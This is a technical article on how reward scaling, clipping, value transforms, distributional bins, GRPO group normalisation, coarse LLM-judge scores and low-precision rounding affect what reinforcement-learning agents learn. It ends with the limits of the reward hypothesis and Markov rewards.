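| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, no clipping |
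|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within the next dozen seconds or so. The agent maximised a discounted return while the researchers counted total points, so unclipped rewards were not enough to produce a better score.

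### Return-based scaling

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave both the rewards and the values in their original units and rescale only the prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The program divides this error by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

Here R is the reward, G is the return, and Var and E are the variance and average over all the data so far. The discount factor has a variance because the formula sets it to zero on the last step of an episode, after which there is no reward.

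The formula needs the second term because the variance of the rewards can understate the size of the errors. If an agent receives a reward of 10 at every step, the rewards have no variance, but the returns can reach hundreds and the errors can be just as large. For an agent with a single objective, dividing the errors by σ amounts to changing the learning rate, so it does not change which policy is best.

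Schaul and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with one training run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an ordinary agent. They attribute this mainly to Adam, a common training algorithm that already adjusts the step size for each weight. The method helped a lot when one network learned ten value functions at once, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or raw rewards. Without scaling, the objectives with the largest errors dominated training.

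In the same comparison, clipping surprisingly gave an ordinary agent a significantly higher mean score than the other scaling methods Schaul and colleagues tried. They write that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. Their explanation for the high mean score is that in many Atari games, collecting as many rewards as possible happens to be a good way to score. A designer cannot count on this in other tasks.

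"Impossible to solve" refers to the best score an agent could reach. In van Hasselt and colleagues' results, the clipped agent did better at Skiing than the unclipped one. Schaul and colleagues identify another obstacle in that game. Every step brings a large penalty, but a new network's value estimates start near zero, and lowering them to the right level can take 500 million frames of play. In a preliminary experiment, they instead started the estimates near the average return, and the agent passed human level in under two billion frames.

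Clipping can sometimes bring the objective closer to what a designer wants, as in the game Asterix. The game's six-digit score counter resets to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. With raw rewards, the optimal policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. With clipped rewards, the reset gives a reward of only −1, so the agent has reason to keep playing. The rare −1,000,000 rewards also made the Pop-Art agent's performance collapse repeatedly, because its running statistics react quickly to new data. Return-based scaling, which averages over the whole history, stayed stable.

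Some designers clip at a later stage of the calculation. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, normalise the advantages and clip those to the range from −1 to 1. Part of their training objective then pulls the policy towards a target

π_target(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(clipped advantage)

With the clip, the target can shift at most 46 percent of the probability relative to the earlier policy. Clipping can also temporarily hide differences between good actions. Suppose the baseline is 0 and two actions are worth 5 and 50. Leaving normalisation aside, both advantages are clipped to 1, so the target favours both actions equally. Once the agent picks only these two actions, each half the time, the baseline is 27.5. The clipped advantages are then −1 and 1, so the target favours the better action.

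### Square roots and logarithms

Pohlen and colleagues keep the rewards as they are and compress the value estimates with a function close to a square root:

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. The network learns the compressed values. To compute a target, the program converts the next estimate back to points, adds the reward and compresses the result:

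target = h(r + γ · h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

Larger returns always have larger compressed values, so compression doesn't change the agent's preferences when every action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the compressed targets, which can rank actions differently from the average return. Suppose one action gives 100 points for certain, and another gives 250 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The second averages 125 points, but h(100) is 10.05 and half of h(250) is 8.67, so the agent takes the certain 100. It values the gamble at 78 points and would accept it only for a prize of more than about 320, although any prize above 200 gives the gamble a higher average return than the certain 100.

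The effect reverses for losses. The agent prefers an even chance of losing 250 to a certain loss of 100, because h shrinks negative numbers in the same way as positive ones. The agent therefore avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, although the designer asked for the highest average score.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that their method finds the compressed version of the true optimal values if h only multiplies by a positive constant, or if h is strictly increasing and the environment has no randomness. The proof applies h to both sides of the equation for the optimal values, which works for a curved h only if the equation contains no average over random outcomes. For random environments, they show that the updates converge to a single answer if γ is below a limit, which is about 0.02 for this h, but they trained with γ = 0.999. They also note that even below the limit, the answer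 may not be the compressed version of the true values.

In practice the transform worked well on Atari. Removing it made performance significantly worse in a test on six games, and replacing it with Pop-Art also gave worse results. A larger version of the full agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games and scored 211 in Bowling, compared with 161 for the average human. The agent also learned from an expert's recorded games, so the Bowling score alone does not show that the transform helped. Standard Atari games also have very little randomness, so the agent rarely faced a gamble like the one above.

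Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, use a logarithm for a different reason. At a low discount factor, values shrink quickly with distance from a reward, so the action gaps in nearby and distant states can differ by orders of magnitude. A network that is accurate enough near the reward may be far too coarse elsewhere. On a chain of 50 states, they tested whether the gaps were simply too small. They multiplied the rewards by 100, which enlarges every gap, and separately raised all action values by 100, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values. Neither change made much difference. They concluded that the problem was the unevenness of the gaps, which a logarithm reduces because it turns equal ratios into equal differences. Their mapping is

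f(x) = c · ln(x + γᵏ) + d

where k sets the smallest value that the agent can still resolve, roughly that of a reward of 1 that lies k steps ahead.

Averaging these logarithms directly would badly undervalue gambles. With γ = 0.96 and k = 100, the settings van Seijen and colleagues used on Atari, an even chance of 250 points or nothing would be valued at about 2 points instead of 125. They avoid this by updating in two stages. The program first moves the current estimate a small fraction β of the way towards the new target, in ordinary points, then uses the logarithm of the result to update the network. Over such a short distance the logarithm is nearly a straight line, so averaging after the mapping gives almost the same answer as averaging before it. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the gamble settles at about 118 points, which is below its true value but high enough for the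 agent to choose correctly.

The method handles negative rewards by learning gains and losses separately, then subtracting the losses from the gains. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that it converges to the optimal values even when outcomes are random. The proof requires conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, and β must shrink to zero during training. With a fixed β, a small bias remains. They also tested the method on 55 Atari games, adding randomness by giving each step a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action. It performed strongly at γ = 0.96, but less well at much lower discount factors.

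### Values as probabilities over bins

A value estimate is an average over possible returns. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) proposed learning the whole distribution of returns instead, while still choosing the action with the highest average. Its agent, C51, represents returns with 51 evenly spaced values (bins) across a fixed range, and its network outputs a probability for each. C51 did significantly better than DQN on Atari, according to *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

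Suppose the range runs from −10 to 10 and the bins are 0.4 apart. A return of 3.1 falls between the bins at 2.8 and 3.2. The program gives a quarter of the probability to 2.8 and three quarters to 3.2, so their weighted average is 3.1. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this way of splitting preserves the average if all the returns lie inside the range. The coarse bins therefore do not round the value estimate.

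Returns outside a fixed range are moved to its nearest end. If the top of the range is 10, returns of 12 and 50 both count as 10, and the agent cannot tell them apart. This can also reverse the agent's choice. A certain return of 9 beats an even chance of 40 or nothing, because the gamble's average drops from 20 to 5. Clipping the rewards does not guarantee that returns stay within the range. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of only 0.1 per step adds up to a return of 10, so every policy that earns at least that much at every step looks equally good. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, a range from −r_max/(1 − γ) to r_max/(1 − γ) is always wide enough, but with a fixed number of bins, widening the range makes the bins coarser.

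Designers therefore often have to choose a new range for tasks with different reward sizes, as *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) still uses the fixed range, with the same cut-off at both ends.

The cut-off can also cause a programming error. Programs usually find the two bins nearest a return by rounding its position down and up, then weight each bin by the return's distance from the other. If a return lands exactly on a bin, both distances are zero and its probability disappears. The cut-off moves every return beyond the range exactly onto the first or last bin, so the error would delete the best and worst outcomes. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) marks this as a case that needs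 separate handling.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, combines bins with a logarithm. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, define

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which compresses large numbers of either sign and hardly changes small ones. For some predictions the network learns the symlog of the target directly, with a squared error. Doing this for random returns would cause the same problem as the square root, and the gamble on 250 points would seem to be worth only about 15.

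For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 therefore uses bins whose spacing grows exponentially, from about −485 million to 485 million. It splits each target between the two nearest bins, which Hafner and colleagues call a two-hot encoding, and trains the network to predict these weights as a classification problem. The size of the gradient then depends on the probabilities, not on the size of the return. To read out a value, the program averages the bins in their original units, weighted by their probabilities, so the gamble is valued at 125. Hardly any return falls outside such a wide range, but small errors in the probabilities can change the value a lot. Putting one millionth of the probability in the top bin by mistake adds about 485 to the value.

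Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still describes DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn a model of their environment.

DreamerV3 also divides returns by their spread, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile, before it updates the policy. Dividing by a constant normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but DreamerV3's objective includes a small bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration. Dividing the returns by 100 makes this bonus count for 100 times as much relative to the returns, so the best policy becomes more random. Hafner and colleagues never scale small returns up, because that would amplify noise when rewards are rare. They warn that dividing by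 a standard deviation carries this risk. Group normalisation in language-model training also divides by a standard deviation.

The table below applies each method, in exact arithmetic, to the choice between a certain 100 points and an even chance of 250 points or nothing. The values for clipping are in clipped points.

| Method | Value of the certain 100 | Value of the gamble | When the best policy is sure to stay best |
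|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping rewards to ±1 | 1 | 0.5 | All rewards are in range, or all nonzero rewards have the same size |
| Pop-Art or return-based scaling | 100 | 125 | Always |
| Square-root transform | 100 | 78 | Nothing is random |
| Symlog with a squared error | 100 | 15 | Nothing is random |
| Logarithm with two-stage updates, β = 0.1 | 100 | 118 | β shrinks to zero during training |
| Even bins up to 150 | 100 | 75 | All returns are in range |
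| Exponential bins with two-hot targets | 100 | 125 | All returns are in range |

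## How coarse can a reward be before the learner stops seeing differences?

Rewards for language models are often very coarse. A checking program may mark an answer to a maths problem right or wrong, or a second language model may grade an essay with a whole number from 1 to 5. Training then compares several answers to the same prompt. It treats answers with the same reward as equally good, but it may treat a small difference in reward as a large one.

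### Group normalisation

A common training method for language models is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, the program samples a group of G answers from the model, scores them, and computes the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so the program doesn't need a second network to estimate values, which saves a lot of memory.

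Suppose three of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Group normalisation gives the right answers an advantage of 1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. The advantages would be the same if a right answer earned 100. Group normalisation can therefore handle rewards of very different sizes without clipping them, but it discards the size of the differences between rewards.

### When every answer gets the same reward

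If all eight answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that prompt, whether all the answers were right or all were wrong. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this failure in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

How often every answer in a group gets the same reward depends on how hard the prompt is. If the model succeeds with probability p, eight answers all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1 percent at p = 0.5, but 43 percent at p = 0.9 or 0.1 and 92 percent at p = 0.99. Larger groups make it less likely. With sixteen answers, the probability at p = 0.9 or 0.1 falls to 19 percent.

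He and colleagues trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 500 maths problems of medium difficulty, with eight answers per group. Between 28 and 45 percent of the groups collapsed, depending on the model. Across 245 training runs, those with higher collapse rates in the first 100 steps tended to have lower final accuracy (correlation −0.785). But the runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation does not show how much the collapse itself lowers accuracy.

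The problem can grow as training succeeds. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained a model to operate phone apps. The share of advantages with magnitude below 0.01 rose from 14 percent early in training to 48 percent later, as the model's repeated attempts more often all chose the same action. Their training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the advantages vanish, only this penalty remains, so the update pulls the model back towards its starting point.

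The repair that He and colleagues propose adds invented rewards to a collapsed group before computing the mean and standard deviation. For example, if all eight answers are wrong, the program might add one invented reward of 0.1. The mean is then 0.011 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.35. If all eight are right, an invented reward of 0.5 gives each an advantage of 0.35. The repair makes the whole group less likely if the answers were wrong and more likely if they were right, but it doesn't rank the answers within the group, because all eight still have the same advantage.

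With the repair, the collapse rate fell to between 11 and 18 percent, and average accuracy over seven benchmarks was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Part of that gain came from models losing less accuracy during training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, all six models did worse after GRPO than before training, and with the repair five of the six still did worse than before training.

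A program can also discard collapsed groups or replace them with new ones. On a set of harder maths problems, one 7-billion-weight model scored 65.0 percent with GRPO, 67.1 percent when the program discarded collapsed groups, and 68.3 percent when it replaced them, which took 80 percent more sampling. With invented rewards, the model scored 74.1 percent without extra sampling.

Unlike these methods, a finer reward can distinguish a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one. If a program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, a group of failed programs will often receive several different rewards, and the model can learn from the best program in the group.

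### When two goals count as one

Designers often add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the required format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how group normalisation can then hide a difference in these rewards.

Suppose two answers are scored on two goals, with a yes/no reward for each goal. If one answer meets neither goal and the other meets one, their totals are 0 and 1, and their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (Liu and colleagues divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation. The other examples here divide by G, which would give −1 and 1.) If the second answer meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, so the update is just as strong for meeting one goal as for meeting both.

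Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group, add the results, and then rescale all the advantages in the batch together. Before the rescaling, the advantages are ±0.71 when one goal is met and ±1.41 when both are.

Normalising each reward separately still misses some differences. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each meet exactly one of two goals. The first two answers meet one goal and the third meets the other. All totals are 1, so GRPO gives all three answers an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that their method would give non-zero advantages, which is true of each reward on its own. But if the two rewards have equal weight, each answer's advantage on one goal is the negative of its advantage on the other,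 so the summed advantages are also zero.

The method can also change how much each goal counts. Suppose that four of eight answers are correct and seven have the right format, and that the badly formatted one is correct:

| Answers | Total reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, right format | 2 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Four wrong, right format | 1 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
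| One correct, wrong format | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |

The last column shows the values before they are rescaled across the batch. GRPO treats the wrong answers and the badly formatted one alike because their total rewards are equal. Normalising the rewards separately penalises the badly formatted answer much more, because format errors are rare in this group. A designer who cares mainly about correctness might not want this, and would have to give the format reward a smaller weight.

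Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to request the right function from another program in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 30.2 percent accuracy with GRPO and 32.8 percent with separate normalisation. It formatted 76.3 percent of answers correctly with GRPO and 80.7 percent with separate normalisation. With GRPO without the division, the model reached 29.3 percent accuracy but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the scale of the rewards may also have contributed. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups whose answers differed only in format had small advantages.

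They then trained three models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Separate normalisation gave higher accuracy than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons and tied in one. GRPO led by less than a point in the other four. The largest gain was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model scored 29.4 percent with separate normalisation and 23.1 percent with GRPO. It had scored 29.8 percent before training, but more than 90 percent of its answers were too long. Both methods shortened the answers at some loss of accuracy, but the loss was much smaller with separate normalisation.

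Giving the length reward only for correct answers also helped. Halving its weight had little effect, because it was so much easier to earn than the reward for correctness. With the restriction to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score under separate normalisation rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the 55.4 percent it had before training, but its share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

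### When a rounding step counts as a full success

Group normalisation can also enlarge a meaningless difference. Suppose a reward model, a network trained to score answers, gives scores near 10 and stores them in BF16, where neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart. Seven answers score 10 and one scores 10.0625. The mean is 10.0078 and the standard deviation 0.0207, so the top answer has an advantage of

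0.0547 / 0.0207 = 2.65

A single correct answer among seven wrong ones has the same advantage. In a group of G answers where all but one have the same reward, the remaining answer's advantage always has magnitude √(G − 1), however small the reward gap. An ε of 0.0001 would change the result here by only half a percent.

The true scores behind those numbers might be 10.030 for the seven and 10.032 for the top answer. Exact arithmetic would give the same advantage of 2.65, because the formula ignores the size of the gap. Rounding does harm when it creates a gap that should not exist. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, note that a program's low-precision results for identical inputs depend on how many inputs it processes together. Two copies of the same answer could therefore get scores one BF16 step apart, and GRPO would treat one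 as a clear success. If the true scores all lay between 9.97 and 10.03, BF16 would store every one as 10 and every advantage in the group would be zero.

Without the division, the top answer's advantage would be 0.055, compared with 0.875 for one correct answer among eight. A designer could also set a minimum for the standard deviation, large enough that a difference of one rounding step stays small after the division. DreamerV3's rule of never scaling up small returns serves the same purpose.

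### Judges that return whole numbers

Many tasks have no checking program, so designers use a language model as the judge. A judge that can return only whole numbers creates many ties. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two proof steps that deserve 3.6 and 4.4. Both round to 4, although the second is clearly better.

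A language model judge often computes finer information than it returns. Before it writes a score, it computes a probability for each possible next token, including every grade. A program normally keeps only the most likely grade, but it can also compute the average of all grades, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives grade 4 a probability of 0.6 for each of two answers, with the remaining 0.4 on grade 3 for the first answer and on grade 5 for the second. The most likely grade is 4 for both answers, but the averages are 3.6 and 4.4.

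*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test. When the judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without giving explanations, using the average raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

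Ties explain much of the difference. The most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17 percent of the pairs with GPT-4o and 35 percent with Llama. In those tied pairs, the average grade agreed with the human choice 72 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 69 percent with Llama, which is better than chance. Offering the judge more grades was less effective than using the average. With a scale of 1 to 99, ties fell to 24 percent for Llama but rose to 20 percent for GPT-4o. This may be because judges use a few numbers on a long scale much more often than the rest.

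Having the judge write an explanation before scoring can also make its probabilities less informative. After writing an argument for a certain grade, a judge tends to put nearly all its probability on that grade. Llama's average score was 79.3 percent accurate without an explanation and 72.7 percent with one.

A coarse scale can also make a judge's scores conflict with its pairwise choices. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had judges score answers separately and then choose between them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B and a five-point scale, the scores conflicted with the choice in 23.3 percent of the pairs. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced this to 14.9 percent. The count includes pairs in which the judge gave equal scores but preferred one answer, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

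The same researchers tested whether finer scores lead to better training. They used a judge's scores to pick the better of two answers, then trained a model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. An 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on the finer scores won 24.2 percent of comparisons with a reference model, against 20.9 percent for one trained on five-point scores. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the figures were 18.8 and 15.1 percent. Correcting for answer length, which can sway the judge in these comparisons, shrank the gains to between 1 and 2 percentage points. The experiment changed the scale and the averaging together, so it does not show which of them helped.

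Ji and colleagues trained a small judge to grade steps in formal proofs so that its average grade would match experts' fractional scores. It ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for a judge trained on rounded grades and 81.2 percent for a conventional reward model that outputs a single number. They tested it on only 400 records and have not yet tried the scores in reinforcement learning.

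### Ties from low-precision scoring

Even a judge with a continuous scale produces ties if its scores are stored too coarsely. The last step is often the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns the network's raw output x into a number between 0 and 1. Just below 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so the sigmoid of any x above about 6.24 rounds to exactly 1. In FP32, this happens only when x is above about 17.3.

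Yang and colleagues measured such ties in search systems, where a network scores how well each document matches a query. They ran the networks in BF16 and converted only the final scoring step to FP32. For one query, this separated several documents that had all scored exactly 1, giving them scores such as 0.99948, 0.99933 and 0.99929.

One model's measured ranking quality could vary by 25.6 points out of 100 with the final step in BF16, depending only on how the program ordered tied documents. With the final step in FP32, it could vary by 1.1 points. The ties had also changed which model seemed better. This model scored 75.0 and a competitor 74.5 when the program left tied documents in their original order, but they scored 68.4 and 74.2 when averaged over all possible orders. Relevant documents tended to come first in the test data, so the original order favored the model with more ties.

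The change removed most ties near the top of the list but not further down. On a larger collection of tests, the average number of distinct scores rose from 9.22 to 9.75 among the top ten documents, but only from 81.3 to 84.1 among the top hundred. Running the whole network in FP32 raised the top-hundred figure to 99.9. Converting a number to FP32 can't restore digits that earlier steps rounded away.

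Yang and colleagues did not test reward models, and the studies of judges above did not measure how often BF16 makes a reward model's scores tie, so it is an inference from the arithmetic that reward models have the same problem. Many reward models use the raw output of their last layer without a sigmoid, so their ties would depend on the size of the score. Near 10, any two scores in the same interval of 0.0625 would tie. The last layer usually multiplies a list of numbers by a list of weights and adds up the products. Yang and colleagues also tested search models that compute their scores this way, and doing this step in FP32 eliminated the measured effect of tie order. The same change would take little compute to try on a reward model.

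### Stochastic rounding

Rounding to the nearest number gives the same result every time, so repetition doesn't reduce the error. Stochastic rounding instead chooses between the two neighbouring numbers at random, with the nearer one more likely. The BF16 neighbours of 10.01 are 10 and 10.0625. The number lies 16 percent of the way up, so the program stores 10.0625 with probability 0.16 and 10 with probability 0.84. The average is

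0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 10.0625 = 10.01

Stochastic rounding keeps small additions to a large total from being lost every time. If a program adds 0.01 to a BF16 total of 10 a hundred times, about 16 of the additions raise the total by 0.0625 and the rest leave it unchanged. The total ends at 11 on average, and typically within about 0.2 of that, whereas rounding to nearest would leave it at 10.

With random rounding, a judge's scores of 3.6 and 4.4 would no longer always tie. The 3.6 becomes 3 or 4 and the 4.4 becomes 4 or 5, with an average difference of 0.8. They tie 36 percent of the time, and otherwise the better answer gets the higher grade. A program that draws the grade at random from the judge's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely grade, also preserves the average difference, because the average of the draws is the judge's average grade.

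Random rounding adds noise. If eight answers all deserve 3.6, exact scores give them zero advantage, while random rounding usually produces a mixture of 3s and 4s, which GRPO turns into advantages of around 1 in size. These errors average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable, so there is no reason to round at random in a program that can store 3.6.

How much noise a learner can tolerate is easiest to work out for a bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives a random reward each time. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Stochastic rounding to a single bit turns a reward of 0.54 into 1 with probability 0.54 and into 0 otherwise. Each option's average reward stays the same, so the best option remains the best. Many standard guarantees for bandit methods assume only that rewards lie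 between 0 and 1, so they hold unchanged for one-bit rewards.

Learning can take longer, though. Suppose two options have average rewards of 0.52 and 0.54, and single rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. To make the difference of 0.02 twice as large as its standard error, the agent has to try each option n times, where

n = 20,000 × (variance of one stored reward)

Exact rewards have a variance of 0.01, so n is 200. One-bit rewards have a variance of about 0.25, so n is about 5,000. Three bits allow eight evenly spaced values, 1/7 apart. Stochastic rounding adds at most a quarter of the squared spacing to the variance, or 0.0051, so n is at most about 300. With four bits, n is at most about 220, and further bits reduce it very little. If the exact rewards are already yes/no, one bit represents them without loss.

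These figures depend on knowing a narrow range in advance. If rewards could lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, three-bit values would be about 143 apart, and the learner would need a very long time to detect small differences through the rounding noise. Subtracting a running average before rounding, as in reward centering, lets the same few bits cover a narrower range if large deviations are rare.

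### When a coarse reward is enough

A coarse reward can teach fine distinctions if its average still depends on quality. Even when each answer is only marked right or wrong, a way of reasoning that succeeds 60 percent of the time earns more reward over many answers than one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. In the study of advantage collapse, GRPO raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 11.1 to 16.5 percent using a single-bit reward for each maths answer.

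Natural variation in scores can preserve differences that rounding would otherwise erase, as stochastic rounding does. Suppose a judge's scores for two kinds of answer average 3.6 and 4.4, and single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. After rounding to the nearest whole number, the averages are still about 3.6 and 4.4, because scores often fall on either side of a boundary. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the rounded averages are about 3.84 and 4.16, and the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.32. With no variation, as when a judge always returns its most likely grade for the same answer, both kinds always score 4 and no amount of training data will separate them.

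Rewards must also differ within each group of responses being compared. In GRPO, a group whose rewards are all equal gives no reward signal, whatever the average reward over the whole training run. A yes/no reward therefore works best on prompts the model solves about half the time, and gives almost no signal on those it nearly always or almost never solves.

Once rewards are finer than the noise in them, more detail may bring no benefit. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning for a second model whose weights stayed fixed. Part of the reward was the increase in the second model's success rate, estimated from K attempts with the reasoning and K without it. The estimate can take three values at K = 1 (−1, 0 and 1), seven at K = 3 and eleven at K = 5. Average scores on four programming benchmarks were 53.8, 54.9 and 53.2 percent, respectively.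 The differences are too small to show that eleven values are worse than seven, but the extra attempts at K = 5 did not produce a better model.

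## Are there goals that a single number cannot represent?

Longer number formats and finer grading scales can fix most of the problems described so far. But some goals cannot be expressed as a single reward, even with unlimited digits. Others can be expressed only if one reward is enormous compared with the rest, which brings back the rounding problems.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals it covers. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A reward function can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

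The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same coin toss for a banana or chocolate. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

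The fifth condition concerns time. If one history is better than another by some amount, adding the same step at the start of both must multiply that difference by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. This factor is the discount factor, which here may vary from step to step. The value u of a history is then

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(history)

The reward r is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step. Without the fifth condition, the other four still guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

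### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with only two states and two actions that breaks the fifth condition. In one version, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. The designer wants it to press button 1 in one room and button 2 in the other, but does not care which button it presses in which room.

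Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, and b₁ and b₂ those in the second. Over one round, the two acceptable policies earn a₁ + γb₂ and a₂ + γb₁. The two unacceptable policies, which press the same button in both rooms, earn a₁ + γb₁ and a₂ + γb₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, and if both acceptable policies are optimal, all four are.

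This goal is hard to represent with a single number because the right button in the second room depends on the agent's choice in the first. A discount factor can shrink a preference between the second room's buttons but cannot reverse it. Abel and colleagues mention a similar grid task, "always move in the same direction", which allows any of four directions as long as the agent sticks to one.

To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

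Their algorithm finds a suitable reward function, or reports that none exists, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. It needs rewards that can take infinitely many values. If rewards are limited to a fixed, finite set of values, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly. The proof of NP-hardness uses rewards of 0 and 1, so the result is more relevant to pass-or-fail scores than to FP32, which has billions of values.

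### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Whether a reward "expresses" a task depends on the standard used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if the task is one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They use a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward must therefore guide the choice among imperfect ones. They prove that three kinds of goal mostly cannot be expressed by this standard.

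The first kind of goal combines several rewards. A single reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the rewards, with fixed weights, gives the same ranking. This excludes, for example, judging a policy by its worst score. Suppose three routes score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) on safety and speed. The worst-score rule ranks the third route first, but with any positive weights, at least one of the other two gets at least twice the third route's total.

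Risk aversion is the second kind of goal. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by averaging a curved function of the outcome, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the return into such a function for every sequence of states and actions. Two rewards that rank all sequences the same way have returns that can differ only by a positive scale and a constant. The square-root transform described earlier made agents cautious about gains, but it changed how they computed values, not the reward.

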